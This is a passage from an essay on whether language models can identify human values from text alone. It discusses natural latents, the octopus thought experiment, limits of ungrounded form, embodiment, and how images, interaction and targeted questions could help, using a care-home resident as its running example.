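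However, if both motives lead to the same text, telling them apart doesn't improve the model's predictions, so training gives it no reason to do so. Sutskever's argument is therefore a good reason to expect less estimation error and fuller use of the text, but it doesn't apply to identification failures. As Christiano pointed out, a model with the wrong account of someone's mistakes can still predict that person perfectly.

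Sutskever also suggested asking a model what a person with great insight and wisdom would do. Such a person may not exist, but he thought a good enough model could extrapolate their behavior from that of ordinary people. This would be useful if values are what people would endorse on reflection. But the training text contains nothing by people who have finished reflecting, so many extrapolations fit the text equally well.

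Sutskever was more cautious in 2025, when he spoke to Patel again in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He described the training data as the world "as projected by people onto text", noted that it is finite, and doubted that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He also recalled reading about a man who had lost his emotions through brain damage. The man still spoke well and solved puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever suggested that people use emotions to judge partway through a task whether things are going well, and that evolution built these emotions in. He thought it possible, but not obvious, that a model could acquire something similar from text.

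Sutskever's example is about making decisions, which is different from knowing what other people value. He didn't say whether the man could still predict what his friends would choose. A model might learn from text what people's emotions lead them to prefer, even if nothing like an emotion guided its own behaviour.

Text also describes people in so many circumstances that reading it may work like observing behaviour in many environments, provided that the people share values or differ in ways the learner can model. Even so, people care about much more than they ever show. De Font-Reaulx, in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2023), calls predicting the rest from a limited sample the value generalization problem, and argues that human values have a generative structure, in which some values give rise to others. If so, a learner can fill in cases that no text covers.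 For example, a woman who wants a car mainly to visit her sister will probably also welcome a cheap train ticket, even if she has never mentioned trains. But this prediction relies on an assumption about how her values fit together, and the more a learner relies on such assumptions, the more those assumptions need their own evidence.

### Concepts that different learners share

Even if text determines a value, a model might represent it in terms that people wouldn't recognise. The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks this is less likely for concepts that correspond to real patterns, an idea known as *natural abstraction*. His 2020 essay *The Pointers Problem* uses trees as an example. You can learn something about other trees by examining one, so even an alien with a very different picture of the world could recognise the pattern.

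Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when two learners are certain to share a concept in this way. Alice and Bob observe two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Alice explains them with a latent variable $\Lambda^A$ and Bob with a latent variable $\Lambda^B$, which may look nothing like hers. The theorem has two assumptions:

- Alice and Bob make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$.
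- Each latent variable accounts for the whole connection between the two parts. Once we know its value, $X_1$ tells us nothing more about $X_2$.

Under these assumptions, Alice can guarantee that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever variable he uses, if and only if

$$\Lambda^A = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$. In other words, she must be able to work out her variable from either part alone. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets these conditions a *natural latent*. The temperature of a gas in a closed container is a good approximation. Any reasonably large portion of the gas reveals the temperature, and once we know it, the exact positions of the molecules in one portion tell us almost nothing about those in a distant one.

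The proof is short. If each part reveals Alice's variable, the parts have that variable in common. Bob's variable accounts for everything they have in common, so it must contain hers. Conversely, Bob could use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his latent variable, because either accounts for the connection between the parts. Alice's variable is a function of each one separately only if each part reveals it.

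The result also holds approximately when its conditions are only approximately met. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. You can usually tell from the second batch which side came up more often in the first, with an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty remaining, compared with one bit for a fair toss. Wentworth and Lorell's bound then implies that knowing the coin's bias would leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side was more common.

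They also suggest, less formally, why efficient learners might converge on natural latents. A natural latent contains only the information needed to account for the connection between the parts, so a learner with limited capacity has a reason to use it. They cite work by Huh and colleagues as evidence that convergence already happens, though later measurements have made this less clear.

To apply the theorem to values, suppose we divide the reports of the man's overall score in the care home example into two large batches. We can learn from either batch that the total is 4, and once we know this, the errors in one batch don't help us predict the other. The total is therefore a natural latent, at least approximately. If Alice uses the total and Bob uses the pair of scores for comfort and dignity, the theorem guarantees that his pair determines her total. It doesn't guarantee that her total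 determines his pair, because we can't learn from either batch how comfortable the man is.

The theorem therefore applies only to concepts that the evidence already determines, so it doesn't help with a value that the text leaves open. If the text does reveal a value, the theorem offers some reassurance that a very different kind of mind would have our concept of it in some form. Even then, the value may be hard to isolate. A woman's letters and diary both reflect her values, but also her town, her job and her favourite phrases. A variable that accounts for the whole connection between them has to include all of these, so a learner would still have to work out which part is her values. Natural latents also don't always exist.

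### The octopus on the telegraph cable

Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a model trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning, however much text it is given. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what people use it to communicate. In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict the replies. Eventually it cuts the cable and impersonates one of the castaways.

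The octopus manages small talk. When the other castaway sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but it can reply "Cool idea, great job!" without being found out. When a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus can't help. Bender and Koller describe the messages as a projection of what the speakers wanted to communicate, and think it hopeless to reconstruct that intent from the messages alone.

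The octopus fails partly because of a coverage gap. It has listened to only two people, who had presumably never discussed how to use sticks to fight off a bear. An octopus that had tapped every cable in the world would have come across advice about bears and could have passed it on. When Bender and Koller gave a similar plea to GPT-2, a model from 2019, it generated "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give sensible advice, although many of them were also trained on images and human feedback.

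The octopus also couldn't pick out a coconut from a pile of objects, and more messages might not fix this. On a mirror-image Earth, people's hearts would be on the opposite side of the body from ours, and people would call that side "left". Their libraries would match ours word for word, so no reader could learn from the text alone which side "left" refers to. This ambiguity is harmless for a model that only answers in words, because its advice would be correct on either Earth. A robot that has to turn a patient onto her left side would need more than text, but a single labelled picture would be enough.

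For values, the octopus argument matters more for some uses than for others. A model can use a written description of the old man's situation to predict whether he would rather stay in the care home, but a machine that looks after him also has to recognise visible signs of discomfort.

Another difficulty is that people often mean something other than what their words mean. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls this the difference between linguistic meaning, which an expression has in any context, and speaker meaning, what someone intends to communicate by it. A resident who tells her daughter "It's lovely here" may mean "Don't worry about me". Bender and Koller note that speakers can also be mistaken or insincere. Even a learner that knew what every writer intended to communicate would have to infer what each writer valued.

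Their argument is about form alone. They accept that a model can learn some meaning from data that pair words with pictures or state how two passages are related. They also acknowledge that machine translation could challenge their view. If models trained on separate collections of text in two languages translated as well as models trained on translated examples, it would mean either that form is enough to learn meaning or that accurate translation doesn't require meaning. In their chapter of *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), Potts, Icard and colleagues thought it premature to rule out that future models could understand language, and knew of no definitive reason why they couldn't.

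### What a learner can work out from true statements

Ordinary text contains more than form, because people tend to assert things that are true. Programmers, for example, write tests asserting that two expressions have the same value. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, study how much a learner could work out from such assertions. They give the learner a generous advantage by letting it ask whether any two expressions are equal in any context. The learner succeeds if it represents expressions so that a second program, which can't ask questions, can always tell whether two of them are equal.

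This is possible if every expression has the same value wherever it validly appears, as in arithmetic. The learner goes through possible strings in a fixed order, checks whether each one equals the target expression, and represents the target by the position of the first match. "2+6" and "8" get the same position, so the second program can tell that they are equal.

The method can fail if an expression's value depends on context. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of languages, each with its own secret number $M$, which may be infinite. Programs in these languages test whether some number $n$ is less than $M$. If the learner asks about 10, 1,000 and 1,000,000 and finds that all three are less than $M$, then $M$ might be infinite, or it might be 1,000,001. However many numbers the learner tests, if all are less than $M$, then $M$ could still be infinite or just above the largest one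 tested, and these possibilities give different answers for larger $n$. Merrill and colleagues compare $M$ to a cryptographic key, since anyone who knows it in advance can understand the language easily.

The result is less damaging to the case for scale than it first appears. Unlimited assertions would determine $M$, because a finite $M$ would eventually produce a different answer. In the terms used for values, $M$ is identifiable, but no finite set of assertions covers every case. The proof also allows no errors and sets no limit on the size of $n$. If $n$ can't exceed a million, the learner can find every answer it needs with about 20 questions by repeatedly halving the range. Merrill and colleagues say they prove nothing about natural languages, though they expect these to be harder to learn than code.

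Values can have a similar structure. Suppose a woman's diary shows that she would lie to save a friend from embarrassment, from a fine, and from a month in prison. We can't tell from this whether she would refuse to lie if the stakes were higher than any she has considered. That doesn't matter if a system only advises her on ordinary life, but it matters a great deal if the system makes decisions with much larger stakes than any described in the text it learned from.

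### Knowledge that is hard to put into words

Browning and LeCun argue in *AI and the limits of language* (2022) that language is a poor medium for much of what people know. Sentences express objects, properties and relations well, but they leave out most of the detail in an irregular shape, a painter's brushwork, or the movements needed to surf. Reading a musical score, hearing the piece and being able to play it are very different. Browning and LeCun conclude that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence, no matter how long it trained.

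Some of their evidence is out of date. They wrote that language models could remember only about a paragraph, and could explain long division but not do it. Neither has been true of leading models for some time. Their point about compression doesn't depend on these examples, but it covers two different cases. Often people could write a detail down but don't, which is a coverage gap. In other cases, such as the exact strength of a pain, people may have no words that would let a reader recover the detail.

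A system can learn people's values without all of this detail. It can know that a pianist would give up her salary before she gave up playing, even if it doesn't know how her fingers should move. Browning and LeCun's argument matters for values when the missing detail, such as how strong a pain is, affects what someone would choose.

### Values defined in people's own models of the world

Wentworth's essay raises a difficulty that would remain even if people were perfectly rational. People value things as they appear in their own models of the world, and most of those things are latent variables. For example, a woman whose father lives in a care home wants him to be comfortable. She can't observe his comfort directly, so she estimates it from his letters and his face, but she doesn't want him merely to look comfortable.

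Her choices depend only on her estimate, so we can't tell from them whether she wants him to be comfortable or wants signs that he is. Wentworth therefore thinks the problem is the kind of data, not just the amount. He also notes that people care about strangers their choices will never affect, so their choices can't show how much they care.

Asking people directly may not help. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures from different possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one world, a genocide is taking place, but the person doesn't notice it in the pictures. In others, the news shows mass graves, and the person ranks those worlds low. The AI may conclude that people prefer genocides to stay out of the news. The AI could instead ask people to rank its possible actions, but they can't predict all the consequences, and some actions may not make sense within their understanding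 of the world. A premodern thinker, for example, would have had no way to evaluate genetic engineering.

Text is more informative here than silent choices. People write that they were horrified to learn that a cheerful parent had been hiding an illness, and they argue about whether they would want to know of a spouse's affair. A learner that takes such passages roughly at face value can tell the daughter's two possible desires apart, because the passages would make little sense if people cared only about appearances.

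It is harder to know what to do when nothing in the world corresponds to what someone values. Wentworth's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. If there are no ghosts, an AI that uses the person's model of the world will be wrong about the world, while an AI that uses a better model will have nothing to apply the value to. More text may reveal what other people did when they stopped believing in ghosts. Some presumably kept up the rituals for their family's sake, while others dropped them. But there may be no fact about what this particular person would want, in which case a learner has nothing to identify.

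### Relations among concepts and borrowed grounding

In 2022, Piantadosi and Hill responded to arguments like Bender and Koller's by saying that meaning can lie in the relations among concepts. On this view, a model without a back can still capture a good deal of what backache means if it represents backache as something that keeps people awake, eases with rest and makes them short-tempered with their children.

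Such relations aren't enough for the mirror-image Earth, because swapping the two sides leaves every relation unchanged, but few concepts are so symmetrical. If we swapped "comfort" and "pain" in every book, people would seem to pay for pain and take pills to get rid of comfort. A reader could keep this interpretation only by supposing that people always pursue what they hate, like the cake hater who picks the worst option. So for most ordinary values, relations among concepts leave little ambiguity once a learner assumes that people mostly pursue what they like.

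Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, don't accept that such relations give a model the kind of meaning that human concepts have. They argue that human concepts rest on perception, physical contact with things, and communities in which people must give reasons for what they say. People who write that snow is white have usually seen snow, whereas a model learns only that people write this. In their view, models avoid the problem of connecting words to the world by using text whose authors have already made the connection.

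This dispute is mainly about understanding, and a learner can identify values whether or not it understands them in the disputed sense. If a nurse writes that a patient is in pain, a reader can correctly report this without having felt the pain. Floridi and colleagues agree that patterns in text mirror the structure of the world because the writers live in that world. A learner that relies on the writers' contact with the world has trouble identifying values only where the writers left something out or got it wrong.

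Their standard for a sound answer shows how this can happen. An answer is sound if a well-informed person could have drawn it from reliable human content, and they acknowledge that a sound answer can still be false. Suppose the only source on the stoic's comfort is his own account, which everyone considers reliable. A model that repeated the account would meet the standard, but its answer would be two points too low.

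### Whether reading people requires a body like theirs

The shared assumptions that let people infer each other's values may come partly from having similar bodies. In a related argument about language, Browning and LeCun say that people understand each other's short, ambiguous sentences because they already share a nonverbal understanding of the world.

Having the same kind of body as the people described in a text could substitute for a theory of human error. Suppose a reader comes across a woman who hasn't eaten since breakfast and snaps at her son. The reader can imagine being that hungry and realise that she might snap at a child she loved. The reader is, in effect, using her own planner in place of the woman's, so she doesn't need to know how hunger affects judgement. If the two planners are similar, this removes much of the ambiguity about which actions are mistakes.

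The evidence that people depend on this is limited. Bender and Koller cite studies in which Dutch children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it, and infants learning English learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds from a person but not from television or radio. They conclude that children need to share attention with someone to learn language. But the people on television had human bodies too, so these studies show the effect of interaction, not similarity. Children also hear far less language than a model is trained on.

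Having a similar body can also mislead. A healthy visitor who imagines lying in the old man's bed may conclude that it is perfectly comfortable. To judge it correctly, he has to rely on what people with bad backs tell him, much as a text-only model does. People who can't feel pain still find images of injuries distressing, so judging what is bad for someone doesn't always seem to require feeling what they feel.

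Text could pass on a similar starting assumption in two ways. Writers explicitly describe many of the effects of having a body, for example when they warn against shopping for food while hungry. A model also has to predict sentences written by hungry, tired and frightened people, including their mistakes, so it may learn a rough copy of the human planner. But that copy doesn't label which parts reflect what people want and which reflect what goes wrong, so the learner still needs a starting assumption.

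In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples supply that assumption. A learner reading testimony about hunger, pain and fatigue would then probably learn the direction of their effects better than the strength, since writers seldom measure how much hunger changed their minds.

### What images, interaction and questions would add

Pictures help most when they come with captions, which link them directly to words. Bender and Koller imagine a model that has a huge collection of text and a huge collection of photographs, but nothing that links the two. They argue that it couldn't answer a question about how many dogs in a photograph are jumping. If text and image models represented the world identically, it might be possible to match the collections by structure alone, but the agreement measured between them so far is too weak to rely on.

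A picture can help a learner identify values if it reveals something the text leaves out. A photograph of the old man's bed might suggest that he is uncomfortable, and since his overall score is 4, the learner could infer that his dignity accounts for most of it. But a photograph, like text, is only an effect of what the learner is trying to identify. As Wentworth points out, a smile in a photograph may be forced, so the learner needs assumptions about faces as well as sentences.

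Interaction lets a learner change something and see what happens, instead of waiting for someone to write about it. Bender and Koller suggest using conversations that record whether the listener understood, including signals such as gaze and stress. Floridi and colleagues describe experiments in which training language models in interactive environments improved the match between language and action in limited domains. In the care home, staff could give the man a better mattress while leaving everything else the same. The change in his overall score would show how much he values the added comfort.

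Targeted questions can be far more efficient than further reading. Suppose the man would pay some whole number of pounds, up to 1,000 a month, for a private room. His letters might never mention the amount, but ten yes-or-no questions are enough to find it, because each can halve the remaining range. A learner can find out whether his scores are (3, 1) or (1, 3) with one question, by asking whether he would stay after the staff cuts.

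These calculations assume that he has a settled answer and gives it accurately. People's prices for bets contradicted their choices between the same bets, so asking what he would pay might give a different answer from offering him the room. The learner must also know which possibilities to distinguish. It can ask about the staff cuts only if it has already considered that dignity might matter. In Wentworth's picture-ranking example, a question misses something important because nobody thought to point it out.

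The stoic would also understate his comfort if asked directly. A learner might get further by offering him a softer bed in exchange for one of his weekly outings. If he refuses, he may be comfortable already, or he may think a man shouldn't give up anything for a softer bed. Offering the same exchange for something he doesn't associate with comfort, such as a better reading lamp, could help tell these explanations apart.
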